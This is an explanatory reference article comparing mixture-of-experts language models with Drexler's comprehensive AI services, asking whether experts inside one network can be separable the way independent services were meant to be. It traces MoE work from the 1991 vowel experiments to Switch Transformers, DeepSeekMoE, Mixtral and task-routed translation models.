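# Mixture-of-experts and internal modularity as a substitute for separate AI services

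## What separate AI services offer, and how to test a network for it

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and run only a few of them on each piece of text. Many large language models now use this design because it lets a model grow very large without running every part each time. It also resembles a design that AI safety researchers had wanted for quite different reasons, in which a powerful system consists of many parts with bounded jobs instead of one undivided general intelligence. How far the resemblance goes depends on what those parts were supposed to do for safety and whether anything inside a single network can do the same.

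### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops that idea at length under the name comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Translating a document is a service, and so is looking for flaws in a bridge design. Building a new translation system is also a service. Drexler calls the services "comprehensive" because a pool of services that can develop new ones has no fixed limit on what it can do. The pool as a whole then has general intelligence, and no single service needs to have it. Drexler was arguing against a view common in the safety literature of the time, in which advanced AI arrives as one agent that improves itself, pursues goals in the world and gets out of control.

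Drexler's running example is machine translation. A translation system takes in text, puts out text and is finished. It may need to know a great deal about chemistry or sports to translate well, and Drexler had no objection to that, because wide knowledge does not by itself widen the task. The classic worry about powerful agents is that almost any long-term goal gives them a reason to preserve themselves and gather resources. For a system whose task ends once it has translated a sentence, pursuing such side-goals would only waste computation, so he expected developers who optimize for speed and price to eliminate them.

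Separate development was also meant to make each release a fixed object that its developers can test before anybody relies on it. For example, the system that translates is separate from the one that builds translators, so it does not have to modify itself while in use. Experience from all the deployed copies goes back to a central development process, and developers test the next version in turn.

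Drexler also wanted separate systems to check one another. If one system proposes a plan and several others criticize it, a deception succeeds only if all of them collude. He thought collusion unlikely among many systems that have different histories, objectives and information, and that keep no memory from one problem to the next.

Drexler did not claim that services are safe. He wrote that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. Someone could use services to build a dangerous agent, and services that depend closely on one another might start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

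### One model underneath many services

The report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, and parts of it have dated badly. It predicts that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. It also says it is difficult to imagine what it could even mean for a single system to generalize across the full range of human knowledge. That is easier to imagine now that the same language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions.

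Drexler revisited his argument in 2023. He admitted he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, whereas with language models one general technology provides many distinct services. He still thought the abstract picture fitted quite well. Developers narrow a general model to a role by training it further on a domain (fine-tuning) or by giving it instructions in the prompt, so in his view generality makes specialization easier. But he conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that packing every ability into one system brings needless complexity, and that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed. He expected the best general applications to keep using several models, even for language tasks.

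Other readers pressed the point harder, objecting that the report neglected foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks at little extra cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that automating any one task from scratch costs 1 trillion dollars, so ten tasks cost 10 trillion. Now suppose instead that a general model costs 999 billion and each adaptation costs 1 billion more. The first task still costs 1 trillion, but all ten together cost 1.009 trillion. Nobody with the second option would build ten separate systems. Specialized models would still exist, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, but they would be trimmed-down versions of the same general model.

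This is slightly unfair to the wording of Drexler's report, which does discuss reusing components and fine-tuning a network that nearly fits a new task. But the report describes many networks to borrow from, while the economics of the example suggest only a handful. This is a safety concern because a flaw in a base model can appear in every service built on it. A critic built on the same base model as the system it criticizes also provides less of the diversity that Drexler's checks depend on.

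If most of the capability now sits in one large model, we can ask whether its internal parts could supply what separate services would have supplied. Drexler gives reasons for doubt. He argued that structured systems come from composing components, and that starting from a unitary system and asking how to divide it can easily lead to confusion. He also noted that when developers train a whole system end to end (adjusting everything together for the final result), its functions might not be identifiable or separable, or open to intensive testing one by one. Large language models are trained this way.

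### What is inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors according to its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions of parameters.

A typical layer has two components. Attention lets the vector for one token take in information from other tokens, so that "it" can pick up something from the noun to which it refers. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately, by multiplying it by a large table of parameters, applying a simple non-linear function and multiplying again. Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

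$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x,\ \text{other tokens})$$

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{FeedForward}(x)$$

The running total $x$ is the residual stream. Every component reads from this total and adds its output to it, and nothing in the sum records which component added what. This description leaves out some rescaling steps.

In an MoE model, some layers have several feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small trained component called the router scores the experts and picks a few to run. Despite the name, an expert does not necessarily specialize in a subject. A network that uses all its parameters on every input is called dense.

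In gradient-based training, the model predicts the next token in a text, a formula measures the error, and calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to each parameter that took part would reduce that error. The training program moves all those parameters a small step in that direction and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Usually nobody assigns an expert its task. The way it comes to perform a task suits the parts of the network trained alongside it, which were changing at the same time.

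### Six tests of separability

Drexler discusses what separate components make possible in scattered parts of his report, and he was mostly writing about whole systems. The list of tests below is original to this reference. It draws on his remarks where they apply and otherwise on Herbert Simon and David Parnas, two earlier writers on complex systems.

| Test | A part passes if | Everyday example |
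|---|---|---|
| Use alone | it does its job with the rest of the system absent | A pocket torch works in a field. A car's headlight needs the car's battery. |
| Removal | without it, its ability is gone and the rest still works | Pull the kitchen fuse: the kettle stops and the bedroom lamp stays on. |
| Independent replacement | other people can train it or swap it without retraining the rest | A tyre from another maker fits the old bicycle. |
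| Own specification | one can state its job, and test it, at its interface | A kitchen scale should show 100 grams under a 100-gram weight. |
| Limited information | it receives only what the interface passes | A courier gets a sealed parcel and an address. |
| Limited authority | it has its own permissions, memory and budget, and its failures stay contained | A hotel key card opens one room until Friday noon, and losing it puts one room at risk. |

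Drexler assumes something close to use alone. He describes components for vision or motion planning that developers test separately and then reuse in new systems. The test has to make a small allowance for services that call other services, as his routinely do. A travel planner that requests translations passes if it works with any decent translator, but fails if it works only with the one it was trained alongside.

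A parable in Simon (1962), *The Architecture of Complexity*, supports the weaker claim that parts can be stable on their own. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of a thousand parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus has to start again each time. Hora works in subassemblies of ten, so he loses only the one on his bench. *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on the essay, counts 111 subassemblies in all (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the finished watch). The subassemblies hold together when he puts them down, but they do not tell the time, so this kind of stability does not make a part usable on its own.

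Removing a part eliminates its ability without damaging the rest of the system only if no other part has the same ability and no other part depends on the one removed. On the first condition, Drexler predicts that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will not, under the right pressure for efficiency, develop an equivalent ability of its own, so the ability would stay in one identifiable place. He argues this from incentives and reports no experiment. Simon's concept of near-decomposability is a better guide to the second condition. As Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarizes it, interactions within a subsystem are stronger than interactions between subsystems, so in the short run each part behaves almost independently.

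Whether parts can be replaced independently affects who can work on them. Drexler says that systems with distinct parts are easier to upgrade, but the older source for this idea is software engineering. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that the benefit of dividing a program into modules depends on the criteria used to divide it. According to Chidera (2022), a short summary of the paper with the same title, one benefit Parnas expected was that separate groups could work on separate modules with little need to talk to each other. Chidera adds that the goal is not to make modules small, by any measure of size. An MoE model may therefore have thousands of small experts without being any more modular.

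Drexler draws on the same tradition when he says that functions (what a service provides) and interfaces (how a client accesses it) define an architecture. A part has its own specification if someone can say what it should do clearly enough to tell when it fails. This doesn't require a formal definition. Drexler points out that people develop translation systems without formally defining translation. They have training examples and measures of quality, and people can tell a bad translation from a good one.

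Drexler's argument for limiting information is hard to dispute as far as it goes. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, even if nobody can decipher the messages that components exchange. The information has to be limited in training as well as in use, since a system can also reveal what it learned earlier. A system can infer some of what it was not given, but only up to a point, since nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from physics alone. This test differs from Parnas's "information hiding" in programming, in which programmers hide a module's design decision, such as the storage format of a table, from other modules so that the decision can change without affecting them. Here, data must be withheld from the component itself.

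Drexler discusses the elements of limited authority in several places. He suggests restricting which other services a system may call on, and monitoring those calls. A system that organizes food production has good reason to consult services for food preparation, but should set off an alarm if it consults one for synthesizing neurotoxins. He also wants fixed instances that start each problem without memory of the last, and lists control over computing resources among the benefits of structure. He is less specific about containing failures, for which Simon's weak links between subsystems are a closer precedent. Drexler also warns that interacting services can show agent-like behaviour, so a collection of parts that passed all six tests could still be dangerous as a whole.

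### Specialized parts that are not separable

A part of a network is specialized if it responds more to some inputs than to others, or contributes more to processing them. This is a much weaker requirement than any of the six tests, which measure separability, so a part can be highly specialized but barely separable.

Suppose the router in the twentieth layer of an MoE model picks one expert for tokens in chemistry texts and almost never otherwise. That expert is specialized by any reasonable standard, but nobody can ask it a chemistry question, because it does not take text. It takes a vector to which all nineteen layers below have contributed and returns a vector that only the layers above can turn into words. If an engineer deletes the expert, the router will pick another for those tokens, and the model may still answer most chemistry questions, since its attention components and other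 layers may also hold chemistry knowledge. An expert from a different model probably could not replace it, because the two models learned different vector representations. The expert can also receive information unrelated to chemistry, because it reads the whole residual stream at its token, including anything attention has copied from elsewhere in the document, such as a patient's name.

Drexler noticed this gap himself. In one chapter he cites a 2017 Google translation system as a striking example of spontaneous division of labour. A managerial component sends sentence fragments to a few experts out of a pool of thousands, and the experts learn during training to specialize in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. In another chapter he observes that the same design can exploit specialized expertise without the clear boundaries between domains that might support safety mechanisms. He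 reasoned that modules for translating chemistry textbooks would do better with access to what other modules had learned from mathematics. He therefore expected the best division to be soft, and to serve efficiency and effectiveness, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part".

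## From the 1991 mixture of experts to sparse transformers

The name "expert" dates from the early 1990s, when it referred to parts much closer to separate services than anything in a current language model. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) described systems made of several complete small networks, each of which received the whole input and produced a whole answer. Another network, the gate, set the weight given to each answer, and the modern router descends from it.

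The 1991 mixture of experts was meant to avoid interference. When one network learns two unrelated tasks, adjusting it for one tends to spoil what it has learned about the other, so it learns slowly and does badly on new cases. With several experts and a gate, a mistake on one kind of case changes only the gate and whichever experts handled it. Hampshire and Waibel had already built such a system for problems where people knew the right division in advance, and trained each expert separately on a chosen subtask. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the system to find the division on its own while all its parts trained together.

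### Blended and competitive errors

Whether the experts end up dividing the work depends on how the designer measures their error. The obvious way is to mix the answers in the gate's proportions and compare the mixture with the right answer:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\|\,d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i\Big\|^2$$

Here $d$ is the desired output, $o_i$ is the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ is the share the gate gives that expert.

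Suppose the target output is 1, two experts output 0.9 and 0, and the gate weights them equally. The blend is 0.45, which is 0.55 too low, so training pushes both outputs up equally, even though the first was nearly right. If they keep rising in step, the error reaches zero when the outputs are 1.45 and 0.55. The blend is then correct, but the first expert is further from the target than when it started. Jacobs and colleagues described this as a strong coupling between experts. Each expert learns to cancel the error left by the others, so a change in one changes the error the rest have to correct.

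Their alternative was a competitive error:

$$E_{\text{comp}} = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}$$

The exponential is close to 1 for an expert whose answer is near $d$ and close to 0 for one that is far away. In training, the formula gives each expert a share of the responsibility for the case:

$$r_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_j\|^2}}$$

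In the example, the two exponentials are 0.995 and 0.607, so the first expert gets about 62% of the responsibility and the second about 38%.

The worse expert learns more from this case, because the push on an expert is its responsibility multiplied by its remaining error. For the first expert, which is the better one, that is 0.62 × 0.1, or about 0.06, and for the second it is 0.38 × 1, or 0.38. Jacobs and Jordan explain in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* that training also moves the gate's shares toward the responsibilities, here from 50:50 toward 62:38, so the first expert will count for more the next time a similar case comes up.

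The better expert learns faster when every expert is far off, which matters most early in training. If two experts miss by 1.5 and 3, the first gets 97% of the responsibility and a push of 1.45, while the second gets a push of only 0.1. With equal shares, the push is proportional to $r e^{-r^2/2}$ for an error of size $r$, which peaks at an error of exactly 1. Beyond that, the further off an expert is, the less it learns from the case, which leaves it free to become good at something else.

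In both examples, training moves each expert's own output toward the correct answer. The other experts affect the size of each update but not its direction. This matters for separability because an expert trained this way has to be able to give a complete answer.

### How the experts divided four vowels

Jacobs and colleagues tested the system on recordings of 75 men, women and children saying four vowels, roughly those of "heed", "hid", "had" and "hod", in short words that begin with h and end with d. The networks received only two numbers for each vowel, its first and second formants, which are resonant frequencies of the speaker's mouth and throat. On a plot of these two numbers, "heed" overlaps with "hid" and "had" overlaps with "hod", but the two pairs lie well apart.

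Each expert was a very simple network that could only draw one straight line across the plot and classify a vowel by which side it fell on. The researchers trained mixtures of four and eight experts on 50 of the speakers and tested them on the other 25. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with about as many parameters. They ran each system 25 times.

All the systems were equally accurate, with 88% correct on the training speakers and 90% on the new ones, but the mixtures learned faster. They needed about 1,100 passes through the data on average, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for the ordinary networks. That advantage may not be robust, because an informal modern re-run, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, did not reproduce the doubling in speed. It found a similar division of the vowels and somewhat better average accuracy than a single network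 of the same size.

The experts specialized gradually. At first the gate gave every expert an equal share of every case, so all of them moved toward the same compromise line through the middle of the data. Then small differences between them grew. In one run with eight experts, expert 5 began to get more of its error from "heed" and "hid", and eventually learned the best line between them. Experts 4 and 6 both came to focus on "had" and "hod", and approximated the slightly curved boundary there with two straight segments. The other five contributed nothing to the final answers.

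This was typical, as the gate ended up using only two or three experts in every run. The number of experts in use therefore depended on the problem. Deleting expert 5 would presumably have left the system unable to tell "heed" from "hid" but still able to tell the other pair apart, as the removal test requires. Experts still did not match jobs exactly, since two experts shared one boundary.

### "What" and "where"

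Another experiment from the same period used experts that differed from one another. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto first ran it on an earlier version of the architecture, and Jacobs and Jordan repeated it with the competitive error. One of nine objects appeared at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and a label indicated whether the system should identify the object ("what") or its location ("where").

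One of the three experts had 36 hidden units (intermediate units between input and output), one had 18, and one had none, so it could learn only simple relations. The "where" task was simple enough for the third expert. In every simulation, that expert learned "where" and one of the larger experts learned "what", although the system was given no information about which expert suited which task. A single large expert could have learned both tasks, or the two larger experts could have learned one each.

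But people had labeled each image with one of the two tasks. The experts received the image and the label, while the gate received only the label, so the gate could not have split the work by object or by region of the retina. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1990) also found that the gate's input strongly influenced how the system divided the work on a more complex vowel task.

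Jacobs and Jordan also trained six experts to control a simulated robot arm carrying different loads. The gate received the identity of each load but not its mass. The system still assigned light, medium and heavy loads to different experts, so it had learned a useful grouping that was not in the labels.

The "what" and "where" experts are the most service-like in the early literature. One can describe what the "where" expert does and check that description on new images. But the "where" expert still received the complete image of the object, and the "what" expert received its position, so neither had limited information.

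### More parameters for the same computation

Google researchers revived the idea a quarter of a century later, mainly to increase how much a network could learn rather than to reduce interference. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that the number of parameters limits how much a network can absorb. In a dense network, every extra parameter also adds computation for every word the network processes. The researchers wanted to add parameters without a matching increase in computation by using conditional computation, in which only part of the network runs on any one input.

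A hypothetical layer has 128 experts with 10 million parameters each and runs 4 of them on each token. It stores 1.28 billion parameters but uses 40 million per token. Doubling the number of experts would double the storage, but each token would still use 40 million expert parameters, with a little extra work for the router.

In most earlier work, the mixture of experts was the entire model, but in 2013 Eigen and others proposed using mixtures as layers inside a deeper network. Shazeer and colleagues built on this proposal by placing a layer of experts between two ordinary layers of a language model, so the experts no longer received the original input or produced the final answer.

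A model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than models that used roughly the same computation per word. On a larger body of text, perplexity kept falling up to 65,536 experts, or 68 billion parameters. The gains were smaller at 131,072 experts, possibly because each input then used too small a part of the network.

Researchers then put the experts into transformers, the stacks of attention and feed-forward blocks that now underlie most language models. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, replaced every other feed-forward block in a translation model with a layer of experts. Growing the model 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion parameters, increased training compute only 3.6-fold. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, built models with up to a trillion parameters. They described their guiding principle as maximizing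 the number of parameters in a simple and computationally efficient way.

These experiments also bear on whether separate services can compete with one large network, since translation was Drexler's running example. Shazeer and colleagues trained one MoE model on twelve language pairs, and it did better than twelve separate translators on eight of the pairs. Lepikhin and colleagues calculated that training 100 separate translators into English would have taken 29 processor-years, against 22 for their 600-billion-parameter model, which translated better on average. Neither comparison was evenly matched. Shazeer's twelve translators had about 3.3 billion parameters in total, for instance, and the single model had 8.7 billion. But the single model also used less computation per word than any one of the twelve, so a developer choosing on price and quality would have had little reason to keep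 the translators separate.

### How the router picks experts

Top-$k$ routing sends each token to the $k$ experts with the highest scores. A layer with $N$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$ handles a token's vector $x$ as follows.

1. The router multiplies $x$ by its own trained weights, which gives one score $h_i$ for each expert.
2. It turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
3. It keeps the $k$ largest shares, and only those experts run.
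4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its share, sums the results and adds the sum to the residual stream.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of chosen experts:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the first two experts run, and the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output and 0.24 times the second's. Some designs rescale the chosen experts' shares to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. Shazeer and colleagues also added random noise to the scores, which helped spread tokens over the experts.

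The choice in step 3 is all or nothing, so gradient-based training cannot improve it directly. The router can still learn because its shares multiply the outputs in step 4. If an expert's output reduced the final error, training raises that expert's share for similar tokens. Training does not update an expert on tokens it did not process. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that a router needs at least two running experts to compare, but Fedus and colleagues ran only one per token and found that this worked as well or better.

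### Even use, whatever the content

Only the chosen experts learn, so those the router selects more often early in training improve more, and the router then selects them even more often. This was harmless in 1991, because a few experts were enough to distinguish four vowels. But in a model built to have as many useful parameters as possible, idle experts waste memory. If the experts run on different chips, the others also have to wait for the ones used most.

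Shazeer and colleagues measured the effect of load balancing in a model with 256 experts. Without it, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load. Adding two penalties for uneven use reduced that to 1.14 times the average, which made the model easier to run. It also made the model better, lowering perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6.

Fedus and colleagues used a single penalty, which training minimizes together with the prediction error:

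$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average share the router gives that expert over the batch, and $\alpha$ is a small weight, 0.01 in the experiments. The example below calculates the penalty for four experts, leaving out $\alpha$ and assuming that $P_i = f_i$ for each expert.

| Use of the four experts | Calculation | Penalty |
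|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the tokens each | 4 × (1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16) | 1 |
| Half each to two experts, none to the others | 4 × (1/4 + 1/4 + 0 + 0) | 2 |
| Everything to one expert | 4 × (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) | 4 |

The fraction $f_i$ comes from counting tokens, so training cannot adjust it smoothly. Training adjusts $P_i$ instead, and lowers it most for the experts with the most tokens. A penalty of 1 does not guarantee even use. If the router very slightly preferred the same expert for every token, that expert would receive all the tokens, but every $P_i$ would stay near a quarter and the penalty would stay near 1. In practice, Fedus and colleagues found that the loads did balance.

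The formula does not depend on what the tokens mean. Suppose a batch has eight tokens, two each from texts on chemistry, law, cooking and football. The penalty is 1 if the router sends each subject to its own expert, and it is also 1 if the router gives each of the four experts two tokens from different subjects.

When the subjects are uneven, the formula gives a lower penalty to a router that mixes them than to one that sorts them. If five of the eight tokens come from chemistry and one from each of the other subjects, a router that confidently sorts them by subject uses its experts in the proportions 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and the penalty rises to 4 × 28/64, or 1.75. Spreading the chemistry tokens over several experts brings it back to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the difference adds only 0.0075 to the total error, so sorting by subject can still give a lower total if it reduces the prediction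 error by more than that.

Hardware also limits how many tokens each expert can process. Fedus and colleagues gave each expert a fixed capacity, equal to an even share of the batch plus some slack. With 1,024 tokens, 128 experts and 25% slack, each expert can process at most ten tokens. Any further tokens sent to that expert skip it, and their vectors pass to the next layer unchanged. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens. Lepikhin and colleagues used a similar limit with two experts per token. In such systems, whether an expert processes a token can depend on which unrelated tokens are in the same batch.

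### Small experts, shared experts and current sizes

In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) identified two problems with having only a handful of experts in each layer. Tokens on very different subjects go to the same expert, which then has to store unrelated knowledge. And since almost all tokens need some of the same basic knowledge, many experts learn it separately and waste space on copies.

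To reduce the mixing of different kinds of knowledge within each expert, DeepSeekMoE splits experts into smaller ones and runs proportionally more of them, keeping the total size and computation the same. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router chooses 8 of 64, which allows 4,426,165,368. To reduce the copying of the same knowledge across experts, DeepSeekMoE also runs one or more shared experts on every token. With one shared expert in this example, the router chooses 7 of the remaining 63.

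Dai and colleagues defined specialization as each expert having focused knowledge that does not overlap with the others'. That definition would suit a safety researcher, but they wanted specialization for efficiency. Their 16-billion-parameter model achieved that efficiency, performing about as well as Meta's dense LLaMA2 7B with roughly 40% of the computation.

They also warned that forcing a model to use its experts strictly equally makes it worse. They used a weak penalty for imbalance between experts and a stronger one for imbalance between devices, each of which held a group of experts.

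Combining many small experts with a shared one is now a familiar design. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the company's largest open-weight model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them at a time, or about 5%. Gerke, in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, had reported 49 billion active parameters for the preview version. The model has 128 experts, four of which run alongside one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which cites the model's documentation. Its predecessor had 675 billion parameters and used 41 billion, or 6%, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).

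These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the model the router controls. If the 128 experts are equal in size and four of them run in every such layer, they hold about 1.03 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion run on a given token. The other 20 billion or so parameters run on every token, so they account for nearly two fifths of the computation per token, even though the experts hold about 98% of the parameters.

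### What the purpose implies for the six tests

Parnas argued that the benefit of dividing a system depends on the criterion used to divide it. In an MoE layer, that criterion is mostly throughput. Shazeer and colleagues switched whole blocks on and off because graphics chips are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and they made the blocks large enough that computing would take longer than moving data between chips. The experts within a layer are usually the same size because that is convenient. There is little reason to expect boundaries chosen this way to match the boundaries of a job.

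The use-alone test has become harder to pass since 1991. Under the competitive error, every expert had to give a complete answer. The early system mixed these answers when it classified a vowel, but only after training each expert to be right by itself. In current models, an expert contributes a correction to a vector, and the training error is measured only on the final prediction. This is much closer to the blended error, and it restores the coupling that Jacobs and colleagues set out to remove. Running one expert per token does not change this, because the expert's output is still added to a sum that every other layer contributes to.

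Experts are hard to replace independently because different models learn different representations, and joint training gives developers no reason to keep the representation fixed even between versions of the same model. An engineer could still swap in an expert from elsewhere without a technical error, because all the experts in a layer accept and return vectors of the same length.

Training also doesn't give each expert its own specification. The "what" and "where" tasks had labels that people could test an expert against. Training an ordinary language model involves measuring whether the model predicted the right token and whether the work was spread evenly across the experts, and neither measure defines what any one expert should do.

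Mixture-of-experts designs have never aimed to limit the information an expert receives. Even in 1991, every expert received the full input. A modern expert receives fewer tokens than a dense block would, but it gets the complete vector for each one. An expert's capacity is a kind of budget, so it resembles a limit on authority, but it serves to protect the hardware from overload. When an expert reaches its capacity, the excess tokens go without its contribution.

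Designing for efficiency partly serves the safety goal of being able to remove an ability by deleting an expert. Two experts with the same knowledge waste capacity, so designers such as Dai and colleagues have a commercial reason to keep each ability in one expert, and deleting an expert with unique knowledge should at least make the model perform worse. But load balancing spreads common subjects over several experts, fine-grained routing uses many experts for each token, and the other experts all depend on knowledge in a shared expert. The formulas alone do not show which of these pressures is stronger in a trained model.

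## Routing by token, routing by task, and the layers every input shares

Mixtral 8x7B is a language model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023. In every layer, a router picks two of eight experts to process each token. According to Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), the model uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters on each token. The total is smaller than the name suggests, since eight separate models with 7 billion parameters each would have 56 billion.

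Those numbers are enough to work out the size of the shared layers, the parts that process every token whichever experts the router picks. They include attention and the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. Let $S$ be the number of parameters in the shared layers, and let $E$ be the number in one expert per layer, added up over all the layers. The whole model contains eight such sets of experts, and a token uses the equivalent of two:

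$$S + 8E = 46.7 \text{ billion}, \qquad S + 2E = 12.9 \text{ billion}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $6E = 33.8$ billion, so $E$ is about 5.6 billion and $S$ about 1.6 billion. The dimensions given in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) confirm the figure for $E$. In each layer, an expert has three tables of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or 176 million parameters, which comes to 5.64 billion across 32 layers.

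One expert per layer plus the shared layers comes to about 7.2 billion parameters, roughly the size of Mistral 7B, a dense model with the same architecture apart from the experts. That presumably explains the name. Eight separate models of this size would have about 58 billion parameters, because each would need its own copy of the shared layers.

In Mixtral, expert 3 in one layer has no tie to expert 3 in the next, so the experts do not form eight models that share some parts. The number is only a position in a list. An engineer could renumber the experts in layer 20, reorder the router's weights to match, and get the same outputs. Combining expert 3 from every layer would produce a network of the right shape, but one that was never trained as a unit. The router makes a new choice in each layer from 28 possible pairs of experts, so a token has $28^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{46}$, possible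 routes through the 32 layers.

### One sentence in two layers

Suppose Mixtral processes the sentence "Ana sold the piano because it buzzed", with each word as one token. The table uses invented expert numbers.

| Token | Experts in layer 10 | Experts in layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 4 | 3 and 8 |
| sold | 2 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| the | 4 and 8 | 1 and 2 |
| piano | 3 and 7 | 2 and 5 |
| because | 1 and 6 | 4 and 7 |
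| it | 4 and 8 | 2 and 6 |
| buzzed | 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 |

Within each layer, attention runs before the experts. In layer 10, experts 3 and 7 add their output, perhaps something about musical instruments, to the vector for "piano". At the start of layer 11, attention copies part of that vector into the vector for "it". The router in layer 11 then scores the vector for "it", so its selection of experts 2 and 6 may depend on what experts 3 and 7 added to the vector for "piano".

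An expert can therefore affect tokens that the router never sent to it. Finding which experts contributed to the model's prediction after "buzzed" requires looking at all seven tokens. Over 32 layers, that makes 448 expert runs in a model with 256 experts.

Attention could also help the router sort tokens by task. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that a one-layer MoE model can store different kinds of facts, such as "Paris is in France" and "Hindi is spoken widely in India", in different experts. One part of the attention component picks out the sentence pattern, another picks out the subject, and the router uses the pattern to choose the expert that holds the relevant table of facts.

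This proves that suitable parameters exist, but ordinary training may not find them. In experiments on synthetic data, Nandakumar and colleagues got much clearer matches between tasks and experts when they added a training objective that rewarded such matches. Even in the ideal construction, the expert works only because the shared attention component has already prepared its input.

### Routing a translation model by language

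A more direct way to match experts to tasks is to give the router the task's name. Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this for machine translation at Google in *Beyond Distillation*, to make serving cheaper. With token-level routing, a server has to keep every expert ready, since the next token might be routed to any of them. But a translation request always specifies a target language, so the router can choose the experts once, based on that language, and the server can load only those.

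The model had an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Every other layer in each half had 32 experts, of which two ran at a time. The researchers trained it on 30 language pairs, 15 languages into and out of English, with more than 60 million example sentences for Czech but only about 150,000 for Gujarati. For task-level routing, they defined a task either as a target language or as a language pair, but the router still learned which experts to give each task. They also tried choosing experts for a whole sentence, based on the average of its token vectors.

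The table gives some of the results. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the model picks experts | Average BLEU | Peak speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 20.0 | 230,000 |
| By token | 22.6 | 130,000 |
| By sentence | 19.9 | 130,000 |
| By target language | 22.9 | 230,000 |
| By token in the encoder, by target language in the decoder | 23.6 | 230,000 |
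| By a fixed assignment of experts to tasks | 17.6 | 230,000 |

The best task-routed version scored a full point higher than the token-routed model and ran almost twice as fast. The token-routed model spent 27% of its time moving data between chips, while the task-routed model spent almost none. Three of the six task-routed versions scored lower than the token-routed model, so the results don't support the paper's statement that all types of task-level routing did better.

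The fixed assignment is the closest of these to a designer dividing the work in advance. It did as well as token-level routing on translation into English (25.0 against 24.9) but much worse in the other direction (10.2 against 20.4). Still, a network may not need to learn its own division of labour. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel, 2023) reports that models with learned routing often do worse than models that route by a fixed rule of thumb.

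Once a task always uses the same experts, an engineer can delete the others and keep a small translator that produces the same output for that task. When both halves of the model routed by target language, this cut the model from 533 million parameters to 155 million. As with Mixtral, subtraction shows how many of the remaining parameters are shared. Going from 32 experts per layer to two removes 189 million parameters from each half, or 6.3 million for each of the 30 deleted experts, counted across layers. The two remaining experts therefore account for about 12.6 million parameters in each half, or 25 million in total. The other 130 million, or 84% of the small translator, are shared by every language.

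The version with the best translations shrank much less, to 338 million parameters, because its encoder still routed by token and needed all its experts. *Learning to Route by Task for Efficient Inference* (Kudugunta and Firat, 2022) describes the extracted network as seven times smaller than the full model. The paper's parameter counts support that figure only for the decoder, which shrinks from 221 million to 32 million parameters when the encoder and decoder both route by target language.

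Kudugunta and colleagues also compared extraction with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. On eight translation directions, the distilled model scored 26.9, the full token-routed model 28.2, and the best task-routed model 29.0. The comparison with distillation was uneven because the task-routed model, even after extraction, was more than twice as large as the distilled one.

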